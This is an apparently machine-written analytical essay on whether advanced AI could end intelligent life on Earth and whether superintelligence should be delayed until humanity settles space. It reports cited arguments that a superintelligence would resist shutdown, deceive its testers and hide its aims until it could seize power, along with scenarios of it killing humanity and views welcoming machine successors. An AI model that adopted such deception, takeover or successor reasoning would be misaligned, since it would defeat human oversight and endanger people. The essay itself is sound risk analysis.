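# AI as a risk to the future of life and complexity, and the case for delaying superintelligence until humanity has spread beyond Earth

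## The claim, the proposal and the terms they use

Many researchers who study humanity's long-term future think advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could end it. Some see a broader danger, that a powerful enough AI might cut off the development of intelligence on Earth, ending both humanity and whatever might have come after it. That development took billions of years and, as far as anyone knows, has happened nowhere else. One response is to delay building the most powerful systems until humanity is harder to destroy, for instance because some people live on other worlds.

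The proposal to delay superintelligence until humanity has spread beyond Earth combines two older arguments. Advocates of space settlement argue that a single accident can wipe out a species that lives on only one planet. Critics of rapid AI development argue that nobody should build a machine that can't be controlled. Whether it makes sense to settle space before building superintelligence depends on many separate claims about engineering and ethics, and several of the terms in those claims are ambiguous.

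### Existential risk

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Many later writers use this definition. Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they strike), intensity (how badly) and probability. An existential risk is global in scope and terminal in intensity, unlike a world war, which is global but endurable because the survivors can recover.

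"Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than humanity because it includes descendants who no longer count as human and, on a plain reading, machines that people have built. So a machine that killed everyone and went on to fill the galaxy would not obviously have annihilated Earth-originating intelligent life. Bostrom still listed a superintelligence that wipes out humankind among the ways Earth-originating intelligent life goes extinct, and did not ask there whether the machine itself should count.

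The clause about potential complicates the case for delay. Bostrom counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survives but never develops further, and one of his examples is a world government that permanently stops technological progress. A pause on AI that became permanent could therefore be an existential disaster too, like the one it was meant to prevent. Bostrom thought permanent stagnation much less likely than sudden extinction, but added that a substantial slowdown in progress would be a reason to reassess this.

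Bostrom's probabilities are subjective in that they reflect what people know at the time. The first atomic test counts as an existential risk because there was some concern beforehand that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not. Bostrom thought it misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, which was a considered opinion and not the result of a model.

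### Superintelligence and complexity

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field; some sources call it ASI. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) describes systems that could run hundreds of times faster than people, hold enormous quantities of data in working memory at once and combine into groups more effective than any human organisation. He thinks such systems could supplant companies, nations or civilisation. The term refers only to ability. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* points out that the usual definitions leave open whether a superintelligence would have anything like consciousness.

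Complexity is the degree to which a system has many different parts working together in an organised way, as in cells, brains and societies. It has no single agreed measure. Preserving complexity would not necessarily preserve humans or consciousness, since a rainforest would still be complex after the last human died, and so would a galaxy full of unconscious factories. Valuing complexity can even be a reason to build AI. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records one speaker who holds that life is fundamentally about resisting entropy (the drift towards disorder) and building complexity, and that AI extends the same drive.

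We cannot assume that complexity grows by itself. Observers always find themselves on a planet where evolution produced observers, however rare such planets are. Bostrom therefore considers Earth's history, in which simple replicators led to human beings, weak evidence of a general trend toward complexity.

### Background risk and transition risk

Delaying superintelligence trades transition risk for background risk. Transition risk is the one-off chance of catastrophe when superintelligence is first created. Background risk is the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from everything else, such as nuclear war or an engineered disease, and it accumulates during the delay. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) states that delay tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to raise it if the risk from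 AI is comparatively low.

A small calculation shows how the two combine. Let r be the background risk per year and T the length of the wait in years. Let p be the transition risk if someone builds superintelligence now, and q the transition risk after the wait. Suppose also that a superintelligence which arrives safely removes the background risk. The chance of survival is then

- 1 − p without the wait, and
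- (1 − r)^T × (1 − q) with it.

In an example with invented numbers, the annual background risk (r) is 0.1%, the wait is 100 years, and the transition risk without waiting (p) is 20%. The background risk over the century comes to about 9.5%, so waiting improves the odds only if the transition risk afterward (q) is below about 11.6%. To break even, the wait has to cut the transition risk by roughly two fifths. If superintelligence would leave the background risk unchanged, that risk applies with or without the wait, and waiting looks better.

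The transition risk does not necessarily fall with time. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* says it could rise because of war or a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up during a delay and lets a later system advance suddenly. Enhancement of human intelligence could lower it. In 2002, Bostrom favoured speed. He wrote that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and that an early superintelligence would help against other threats, for example by shortening the period in which the world has dangerous nanotechnology but no defence against it. His reasoning works if q is about the same as p, because waiting then adds background risk and gains nothing.

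### A short history

Bostrom's 2002 paper put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth in a rough ranking of sudden extinctions, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that gets shut down. In his example, people ask a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom meant this to illustrate a badly chosen goal, but it also bears on settlement, because the machine would destroy a colony on Mars too. In 2003 he estimated how many possible lives go unlived for each year that humanity delays colonising space.

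The worry reached a much larger public in December 2014 through the physicist Stephen Hawking. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that when an interviewer asked about his new communication system, which contained a basic form of AI, he answered that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) gives his reason, which was that such a system would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and people, limited by slow biological evolution, would be unable to compete. Hawking was speaking of the human race, and his argument does not establish the larger claim that intelligence itself might end, because the AI that outcompeted people would be intelligent.

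Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, made the best-known case for a second planet. By 2015 his goal was to put a million people on Mars, according to Wait But Why's *How (and Why) SpaceX Will Colonize Mars* (2015). In July 2026 he said that the six-month journey works as a quarantine against a pandemic, and that Mars's distance of 4 to 20 light-minutes might protect it from a computer virus or an AI attack, according to the Russian report *Огромное расстояние до Марса = карантин от пандемии, защита от цифрового вируса* (2026). A warning from Earth travels no faster than the attack, so the distance gains Mars time only if somebody notices before the attacker transmits, or if the attack needs instructions to go back and forth. Musk added that lowering the risk was not his main motive and that the idea of exploration inspires him far more.

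Musk's later remarks present AI both as a danger and as something to spread to the stars. Life.ru's *Запасной план для цивилизации* (2026), summarising an interview with the magazine Tablet, reports that he named runaway AI, natural cataclysm and world war as possible causes of extinction, and called for stores of knowledge on the Moon and Mars. But *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026), by the philosopher Émile Torres, quotes a post of 5 October 2026 in which Musk described spreading superintelligence to the stars as "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Torres, a hostile critic, reports that many readers took the post to mean that machines should replace humanity. On that reading, AI is both a reason for going to Mars and humanity's successor there.

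The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) connected AI risk to space settlement in his paper *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. A great filter is whatever makes it very unlikely that dead matter gives rise to a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Garrett hypothesises that superintelligence destroys technical civilisations before they can settle other planets, which would help explain why astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations.

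### The argument in six premises

Nobody in this history laid the argument for delay out in full. Put as steps, it runs:

1. Superintelligence could end the intelligent life that began on Earth.
2. Nothing of equal worth would replace it, whether a newly evolved species or the machines themselves.
3. Spreading beyond Earth would make that ending less likely.
4. Humanity can secure the spread in an acceptable time.
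5. Waiting costs less than it gains.
6. Governments and companies can keep to a delay for as long as it has to last.

The conclusion is that humanity should postpone superintelligence until it has secured its expansion beyond Earth. This depends on all six premises being true. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance of being true, if the earlier ones are true, should give all six together only about a 26% chance. People reasonably insure against less likely things, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it is a reason to examine the weakest premises closely.

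Premise 2 contains two claims, and people often accept one without the other. *Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022) estimates that after human extinction another sapient species might take tens of millions of years to evolve. The figure can hardly be more than a guess, because there is only one known case. As a remedy, the paper proposes AI that can mine, build, make repairs and copy itself, so that intelligence continues after humanity has gone. A reader who agrees has little reason to fear replacement in itself, and would worry only about an AI that destroys humanity and then fails to last.

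Premise 3 rests on a familiar argument made by two of the speakers in *Why They Disagree*. All known life is on one planet, so copies of it elsewhere reduce the chance that a single event destroys everything. This reasoning is sound for an asteroid, but an AI could follow life to other planets.

Garrett's own timescales are discouraging for premise 4. He writes that superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, while a self-sustaining human presence on several planets may take many decades and possibly centuries. Premises 5 and 6 therefore have to hold for a delay as long as the gap between the two. Bostrom, returning to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good.

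### Three versions of the proposal

Writers who want both caution about AI and a more durable humanity make different proposals, and only some call for delay.

In his paper, Garrett calls for quickly setting up regulatory frameworks for AI while also making progress towards a multiplanetary society. In an article for The Conversation, he asks for more resources to get there "as soon as possible". He mentions other people's calls for a moratorium but never proposes delaying AI until there are settlements beyond Earth. This version does not need premise 6 or most of premise 5, because it does not deliberately delay anything. Its weakness is that both measures would come too late if Garrett's own expectations are right. He expects superintelligence well before any enduring settlement, and he describes effective regulation as very difficult, if not impossible.

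Other proposals would delay superintelligence until humanity is more robust in any way, whether or not it has spread beyond Earth. In the scenario *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project's announcement presents as a recommendation, not a prediction, the American and Chinese governments act to push superintelligence back from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the means as slower research, more transparency from the laboratories and a wider spread of power among companies and countries, "so the world is ready when it comes". In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Michael Bess (2020) made an earlier, more open-ended proposal that humanity not build such machines until somebody can show that they are reliably stable and obedient. Bess doubts that humanity will hold back, because the machines would give their makers immense power and the historical record of restraint is poor.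 Neither plan depends on settling space, so neither needs premises 3 and 4.

The remaining version postpones superintelligence until expansion is secure, meaning that at least one settlement beyond Earth could survive and grow indefinitely without supplies from Earth. It needs all six premises. A non-exhaustive search of the web, preprints and news found no author who states it outright. The essay *The Case for Space* comes close in supporting faster expansion, but it presents expansion as an alternative to reducing existential threats, which it argues nobody can meaningfully reduce.

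The term "delay proposal" covers both waiting for robustness of any kind and waiting for secure expansion. A delay for better safety methods is useful only if it makes the transition itself less dangerous, while a delay for settlement could be useful even if superintelligence stayed just as dangerous, provided that the settlers survived a catastrophe on Earth.

Garrett says that AI is likely to be a key tool for the breakthroughs that settlement requires. A delay that held back too much AI would therefore slow settlement and prolong itself, so the rule would have to stop superintelligence but allow the systems that design the habitats.

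## How AI could end the development of intelligence on Earth

The first premise of the argument for delay is that superintelligence could end the intelligent life that began on Earth. Garrett describes two ways AI could do this. In one, AI less capable than superintelligence speeds up a war until the war destroys both people and machines. In the other, a superintelligence eliminates humanity because it has no use for people. Only the war would clearly end intelligence as well as humanity.

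### A war that AI speeds up

Garrett describes how a war fought with AI could destroy both biological and artificial civilisation. Rival groups arm themselves with AI, which makes decisions so fast that a conflict grows far beyond what anyone intended. Automated weapons and defences then lead to a disaster such as global nuclear war. He covers this in a few sentences and claims only that it is possible.

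Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, make a fuller case for the middle steps. They fear that a race between the United States and China would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt some states to let a machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was designed to do. This might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A race would also make it harder to judge who is stronger, because inspectors can't count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Two rival governments could then each believe they would win a war.

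Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. Rendall and colleagues report worries that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that autonomous weapons could quickly disable command systems and even nuclear weapons. Small drones could also do great damage without clearly crossing the line between conventional and nuclear war.

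The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attacks even if a superintelligence planned them, and other analysts expect espionage to eliminate any lead. AI might also make war less likely by correcting misjudgements and helping to monitor arms control. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a first strike can make governments quick to attack even when it is mistaken. That is a good reply about the risk of war, but it doesn't address whether such a war would kill everyone.

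Garrett's last step is the hardest to defend. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, describes looking with two colleagues for a way AI could cause human extinction. They don't think nuclear weapons would do it. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. Humanity is too dispersed to target directly, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. A few thousand survivors could eventually repopulate the planet.

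A nuclear war might therefore end AI but not humanity, which is only half of what Garrett describes. It could wreck the power stations and chip factories that AI depends on while leaving people who could rebuild. A war that ended both would probably need other weapons. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* lists the possibility that AI makes total war more severe through new weapons more destructive than nuclear ones.

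Engineered disease is the most obvious way AI could cause human extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) names new pathogens as one of the two main pathways in discussions of extinction from AI, along with loss of control. Vermeer's team also found that a pandemic could plausibly cause extinction, though this would be very hard to achieve. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. To leave fewer than 5,000 of eight billion people alive, it would have to spare fewer than one in 1.6 million. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably reach nearly 100% lethality. Someone would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves, and armies rarely have a reason to hunt down the last survivors of a war, including those on their own side.

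Delaying superintelligence would not remove this danger, because such a war could happen with weaker AI. The risk of war is part of the background risk that accumulates during the delay. If much of the danger comes from racing, as Rendall and colleagues argue, an agreement that ended the race would also lower the background risk. But an agreement might raise that risk if each side suspected the other of breaking it.

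### A superintelligence with other goals

Garrett finds it hard to imagine that a superintelligence would need biological support. He expects it to develop too fast for humans to oversee, and thinks the results are unlikely to suit human interests. People use a lot of energy and space, so a machine focused on computational efficiency might see them as a nuisance, and it could kill them quickly, for instance with an engineered virus. He asserts these steps without arguing for them. He does argue briefly that the machine would be unlikely to preserve people by merging with them, because they think slowly, do badly in harsh environments and have bodies that are complicated to maintain.

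The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants an international halt to work on superintelligence, and its *The Problem* (2024) gives arguments for much of what Garrett asserts. It first argues that AI will not stop at the human level. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started from scratch and surpassed every human player in three days. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding chips to a computer is much easier than evolving a larger brain.

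A superintelligence would behave as if it had goals. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep steering towards the result whatever gets in the way, and *The Problem*, written mainly by Rob Bensinger, treats this as essentially the same as pursuing a goal. The chess program Stockfish steers towards winning in this way without having any desires. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, keeps the same goal and controls more resources. People who might switch it off or retrain it would therefore be obstacles to its goal.

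MIRI then argues that the AI's goals would be the wrong ones. Developers train a modern AI until its behaviour looks right, rather than writing goals into it, and many different internal goals can produce good behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who left descendants, but it produced people who like sweet and fatty food, including junk food that does them no good. Tests wouldn't settle which goals an AI has, since an AI that has no chance of seizing power in a test may act differently when it has one.

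The essay therefore concludes that people would die because the machine had other uses for the planet, much as builders ignore the crabgrass on a construction site. To argue that it could succeed, MIRI compares a superintelligence to a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, so that a week of their work equals about two hundred years of ours. MIRI acknowledges that experiments take time and that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster. But it argues that fast thinkers would plan more, test less, and favour tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can run experiments quickly.

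MIRI argues for a superintelligence's motive in more detail than for the outcome. It relies largely on analogies to claim that most goals would leave no room for people and that a superintelligence would very quickly gain a decisive advantage. MIRI says that predicting exactly what such a machine would do seems impossible. This is fair, but it means readers must accept the last step of the argument without seeing how it would work.

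#### Would there be time to learn?

Readers of *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong disputed its claim about how fast AI surpasses human ability. One pointed out that in chess, mathematics and essay writing, AI did not surpass people as soon as it could do the task at all. A defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbolic. The speed matters because a few years with AI of roughly human ability would give people time to study it and use it for safety research. One critic thought that three such years would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

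A defender replied by comparing AI development to raising a dragon. However slowly the dragon grows, its behavior while small may not show how it will behave once it can burn the city. The critic answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of situation matters only if there is some reason it should. The critic gave one such reason, which is that an AI working against its makers has grounds to behave well until it can win. The disagreement is then about whether training produces such an AI, and a gradual approach gives people more chances to find out.

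#### Would it bother to kill us?

Garrett suggests that an AI might kill people because keeping them alive takes a lot of resources. A reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep humanity alive with much less than a trillionth of its resources, and with much less than a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity would seriously inconvenience it. A trillionth of humanity's resources today is about $100 a year. With so few resources needed, even a slight preference for human survival, or for human death, would determine what the AI did.

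MIRI's *The Problem* considers a related hope, that a superintelligence would keep people around to trade with. It answers that humanity stopped trading with horses after cars were invented, and that the horses' survival then depended on how much people cared about them. The example counts against the hope of trade, but it also supports the point about slight preferences, since there are still horses because some people are fond of them. This makes Garrett's argument from cost look weak. MIRI gives a better reason why a superintelligence might kill people, which is that they might interfere, although one strong enough to contain them easily would have less need to kill them.

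Another reader expected competition among many AI systems to keep any one of them in check, as markets do with firms. One reply was that copies of a few models might share the same aims and cooperate. Another was that competing machines could legally take everything from people through contracts, lobbying and property law. People might then lose control even if no one had set out to kill them.

#### Could it succeed?

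Vermeer's team did not ask whether an AI would try to kill everyone, only whether it could. They concluded that it would need to

- have extinction as an objective
- control the physical systems that create the threat, such as chemical plants
- persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough
- keep going without people, because it would have to pursue the survivors after society collapsed.

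They thought it would fail if it lacked any one of these. Besides disease, the only other plausible method they found was to heat Earth until humans could not live anywhere. A few hundred megatons of very powerful greenhouse gases could do this, which is less than the mass of plastic people make each year. Vermeer judged extinction immensely hard to bring about but not impossible, and opposed shutting AI development down.

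*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the team left out loss of control. An AI might manipulate what people believe until they no longer resisted, or steal money and hire people to do what it could not. The essay calls the team's main conclusion vastly overconfident. This criticism is only partly fair, because Vermeer's list already includes persuading people. The remaining dispute is over how difficult persuasion and concealment would be for something much cleverer than its opponents. The essay admits that its scenario is speculative and that calculation would do little to prove or disprove it.

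### What recent evidence shows about loss of control

The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that today's AI systems cannot make humanity lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios adds that AI would first have to get much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The finding applies to the systems available for study, and it doesn't predict how long AI will lack these abilities.

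Axios also reports recent cases of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, acting autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the rogue AI some people fear. These cases are evidence against the idea that AI does only what its users intend, and they make part of the second route more believable, especially the steps involving unwanted goals and weak oversight. But an agent that breaks into a computer system still runs on electricity and chips that people supply. The incidents therefore provide little evidence about Vermeer's last condition, that the AI can keep operating without people, and they do not show that any system could kill everyone.

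MIRI warns that the first AI systems to deceive their testers will do it badly, and that observers may wrongly conclude the behaviour is harmless. *The Problem* cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which a model given secret instructions in training hid them during evaluations and reasoned incompetently about when to lie. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test. Failed deception would support the theory, and good behaviour might be successful deception, so almost any result fits. Evidence about a model's internal workings would help more, but MIRI says researchers still understand those poorly.

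*Why They Disagree* compares the AI scientist Yann LeCun, an optimist, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist. LeCun expects people's own AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of AI to keeping an enormously complex program free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Better evidence might narrow the disagreement. If people contained some AI failures, that would be some evidence for LeCun's view that recovery is possible, though Yampolskiy could answer that a superintelligence would allow no second chance.

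### Four ways it could end

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and from a permanent loss of human control. These categories describe what happens to people, but whether intelligence on Earth ends also depends on what happens to AI systems.

| End state | What has to happen | Intelligence on Earth |
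|---|---|---|
| Nothing intelligent is left | A disaster kills every human, or leaves too few to recover, and also stops the machines | Ends |
| Machines outlast people, then fail or stagnate | People die out before the machines can renew their own power, factories and spare parts, or the machines survive but never develop further | Ends, or stops developing |
| Machines thrive and expand | Machines can run and repair a whole industrial economy without people | Continues |
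| People live on without control | Machines hold the real power, and people have no realistic way to get it back | Continues |

To leave nothing intelligent on Earth, a disaster would have to kill all humans and also destroy the computers and industry that AI depends on. Nuclear war could destroy industry, but some people would probably survive. A pandemic might kill nearly everyone but would not damage computers. A war fought with both nuclear and biological weapons comes closest to meeting both conditions. Even then, other animals would remain, and intelligence might evolve again over a very long time, unless the disaster also made the climate unlivable for them.

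A pandemic alone could bring about the second end state. Chips fail, power stations need fuel and repairs, and replacing either takes mines, refineries and factories. Today people do much of that work. If everyone died while machines still depended on it, the machines would run for a while and then stop. A fairly weak AI that helped somebody release a pathogen could cause this, and so could a more capable one that misjudged how much it still needed people.

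A true superintelligence is less likely to make that mistake. *The Problem* predicts that it would make itself indispensable or undetectable until it could strike decisively, and a machine that plans so carefully would presumably secure its own power and repairs first. If Vermeer is right about pursuing survivors, it would also need some independence to finish killing humanity. So the abilities that would make a superintelligence most dangerous to humanity would also help it outlast humanity. It might still stagnate, for instance by pursuing one narrow goal forever, but neither account shows that it would.

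Garrett concludes that AI may end both biological and post-biological civilisation. The war he describes could do that, but he gives no reason why superintelligent machines would die out, and he describes machine civilisations as especially well suited to exploring space. Superintelligence as he describes it leads more naturally to the third end state. Whether that would be a loss depends on what one values in intelligent life.

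The fourth end state could happen without a disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how institutions could hand one decision after another to AI until people, perhaps living in comfort, no longer had any meaningful influence. This loss of influence becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to take the decisions back. It could be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but intelligence would continue in both people and machines.

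The first premise is therefore much easier to defend as a claim about humanity than as a claim about intelligence. Only the first two end states would end the development of intelligence on Earth, and weaker AI or people using it are at least as likely to cause them as a superintelligence is. Delaying only superintelligence would leave much of that danger in place.

### How likely experts think it is

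Published estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction range from 0 to more than 90%, partly because some are conditional and others are not. In 2025 Vermeer reported that forecasters often put the chance by 2100 at 0 to 10%, though he doubted that such figures were much use for making policy. *The Problem*, by MIRI's research leadership, puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively and soon. The two figures are consistent if governments are likely to respond strongly, but MIRI and these forecasters also disagree about how dangerous AI is.

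Small changes in wording can matter even when the same person gives both estimates. MIRI quotes two statements by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI. In one, he called it reasonable to tell governments that there is a 10% chance that "these things will wipe out humanity in the next 20 years". In the other, from April 2024, he put "the existential threat" at more than 50%. The larger figure has no time limit and may cover more than extinction, so the two don't necessarily conflict. *The Problem* also reports an August 2023 estimate by Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI. He put the probability of extinction-level catastrophes from superintelligence between 10% and 90%, a range so wide that it mostly expresses uncertainty.

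Public argument is similarly divided. *Why They Disagree* counted 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI in interviews from one podcast. Of these, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The counts don't measure how likely anyone thought extinction was, and the podcast's guests were not a random sample of experts.

None of these estimates accounts for whether the machines would survive. The chance that intelligence ends along with humanity is the chance of human extinction multiplied by the chance that, in that case, the machines fail too. For example, if the chance of extinction were 10% and the machines would fail in one such case out of five, the chance of losing both would be 2%. Someone who quotes the 10% as the risk to intelligence itself assumes either that the machines are certain to fail or that their survival would not count.

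## Whether machine successors would continue life and complexity

If machines killed everyone and then spread across the galaxy, the universe might end up more complex than it is now. Some people find that consoling, but whether they should depends on what the machines would be continuing. Complexity is the easiest part of this to measure, but we would learn little from measuring it about whether anything of value would be left.

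### What energy rate density counts

The main measure of complexity in big history, the study of everything from the big bang to human society as one story, is energy rate density. In *Energy Flows in Low-entropy Complex Systems*, the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson (2015) defines it as the energy that flows through a system per second, divided by the system's mass. He divides by mass because total energy flow would rank any star above any flower. The Sun gives off 4 × 10^26 joules per second and has a mass of 2 × 10^30 kg, so its energy rate density is 0.0002 joules per second per kilogram. An adult who weighs 65 kg and eats 2,800 kilocalories a day has an energy rate density of about 2, ten thousand times the Sun's.

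The table gives his figures, with the one for the brain taken from his longer survey, *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* (2014).

| System | Energy rate density (J/s/kg) |
|---|---|
| The Sun | 0.0002 |
| Plants | up to about 1 |
| Animals | 0.5 to 10 |
| Adult human body | about 2 |
| Adult human brain | about 15 |
| Human society | about 50 |
| Machines | 10 to 3,000 |

Chaisson prefers this measure because scientists can apply it to anything, and because obvious alternatives, such as counting genes, do badly. Humans have about 22,300 genes, while a banana has about 37,000 and an apple about 57,000. He finds that the scores of newly formed systems have generally risen over 14 billion years. He sees no purpose or plan in that rise, and he doesn't claim that a higher score is better.

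The highest scores in the table suggest that the measure has little to do with what people care about. A Boeing 747-400 scores about 2,700, about 180 times as much as a human brain. Chaisson accepts the implication that modern machines are plausibly among the most complex systems known. But a baby's brain also scores several times higher than an adult's, because it needs so much energy to grow. An astronaut on the International Space Station has an energy share of about 1,000 J/s/kg, compared with 50 for the average person on Earth, but going into orbit doesn't make a person twenty times as complex.

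The score for society also depends on which mass is counted. Chaisson counts the energy that runs buildings and vehicles but only the mass of the people, on the grounds that an ant colony is the ants and not their tunnels. That is reasonable, but if each person's share of roads, buildings and vehicles weighed nine times as much as the person, including it would cut society's score from 50 to 5, below that of a flying bird. For a civilisation of machines, it isn't clear which hardware would count as the population and which as infrastructure.

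### Complexity that takes time to build

Delahaye and Vidal (2016), in *Organized Complexity*, object that energy can do a lot or a little. A compact disc player performs much less computation per unit of energy than a laptop. They favour a measure called logical depth, which Charles Bennett introduced in 1988. It starts by describing an object as a string of symbols, S, and considering the computer programs that could produce that string. Two quantities then need separating:

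- Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces S.
- Logical depth is, roughly, the time that this shortest program takes to run.

A long list of random coin tosses has very high Kolmogorov complexity, because no program can produce it without containing nearly the whole list. But such a program runs quickly, so the list has little depth. A string of a thousand zeros has little of either. A program could compute for years before printing the zeros, but that wouldn't make them deep, because a shorter program prints them at once. A string is deep only if no short program can produce it quickly.

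Living things are deep in this sense because evolution had to build each new structure on older ones. Depth comes closer to what someone might regret losing if life on Earth ended. Delahaye and Vidal suggest that it could help explain what is valuable. For example, a library holds the results of a great deal of thinking by many people, which would be a reason not to burn it down.

However, they also point out that a person who has just died has almost the same logical depth as a living one, because depth records an object's history. A measure that barely changes when somebody dies can't show whether the death of everyone would matter. It would also be hard to use in practice, because although researchers have approximated logical depth for images and animal behaviour, measuring a civilisation would require a digital model of it.

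### Why some people would welcome successors

The successor view holds that machines which replace humanity could carry on what is valuable about life. The roboticist Hans Moravec called such machines "mind children" in the title of a 1988 book. Mindplex's *The elephant at Starbase* (2025), an essay by a space enthusiast, uses the phrase and predicts that AI, rather than flesh-and-blood people, will found an interstellar civilisation. The essay argues that there is no important difference between natural and artificial minds, because AI comes into being through humans, who are natural, and so is the next stage of the same evolution. It describes filling the universe with superintelligent consciousness as humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty".

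The essay describes a gentler outcome than a takeover, in which machines go to the stars in our place and some of our descendants might upload their minds and join them. The author is learning to think of the machines as family, like grandchildren. Other space enthusiasts disagreed about this at an online conference that the author moderated. Frank Tipler wanted to leave expansion to AI, and Stefano Vaj wanted to broaden the definition of "humanity" beyond biology. The other four speakers, including Robert Zubrin, expected AI to play an important part but insisted that biological humans remain essential.

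Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI through rewards), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs took over and killed us all. *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, quotes this question and his view that humans succeeded earlier forms of life and that it is "kind of arrogant" to think ours should last for ever. The supplement also cites a New York Times account of an argument between Elon Musk and Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete and the best to win. When Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital life.

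Sutton appeals to history, but the fact that one species has often replaced another doesn't show that the replacement was an improvement, or that the species replaced had no grounds for complaint. Someone can also agree that humans needn't last forever without agreeing that it would be acceptable for machines to kill people alive now.

A better argument for the successor view is that what matters about people is their thinking and feeling, whether it happens in neurons or transistors. This argument holds only if the machines do feel, which the Mindplex essay largely assumes. The essay predicts a universe full of conscious machines but leaves open whether today's methods could ever produce a sentient one.

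An essay on OUPblog, the blog of Oxford University Press, uses a looser standard for what has to continue, treating information processing as an essential feature of life. Until humans developed language, almost all durable information on Earth was in DNA or similar molecules, and now much of it is in books and computers. In about a billion years the Sun will begin to make Earth too hot for life, so a civilisation will have to leave to last longer, possibly without DNA. The essay doesn't claim that machines could manage this. They would have to keep themselves running without people and adapt as their surroundings changed. Living things do this with very small parts. DNA, for example, stores a bit of information in fewer than 50 atoms.

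Machines that met those conditions would arguably be alive in the sense that matters here. But bacteria are also alive, and few people would think a galaxy full of bacteria made up for the loss of everyone on Earth.

### The utilitarian objection to delay

Some effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, use the possibility of machine successors to attack a common argument for delaying AI. The argument is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth more than reaching a good future sooner. Delay gives researchers time to make AI safer, so delay is right. The critics agree that this reasoning works for an asteroid that would leave no civilisation behind. They deny that it carries over to AI, on these grounds:

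1. A total utilitarian wants the sum of everyone's well-being, present and future, to be as large as possible, and doesn't care which species they belong to or what their minds run on.
2. AIs that displaced humanity would probably go on to build a large civilisation.
3. Many of these AIs would be conscious, or would have preferences of the kind that matter morally.
4. Their lives might go about as well as the lives of future humans would have gone.

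If all this is true, an AI takeover might kill eight billion people and still leave most of the value of the future intact. Anyone who considers it as bad as the asteroid must then care about the human species as such, which is not a utilitarian concern. The critics compare the takeover to each generation dying and leaving the world to new people. They argue that killing everyone would still be a disaster, but mainly for the people killed, and that this risk has to be weighed against what the same people stand to gain from faster medical progress.

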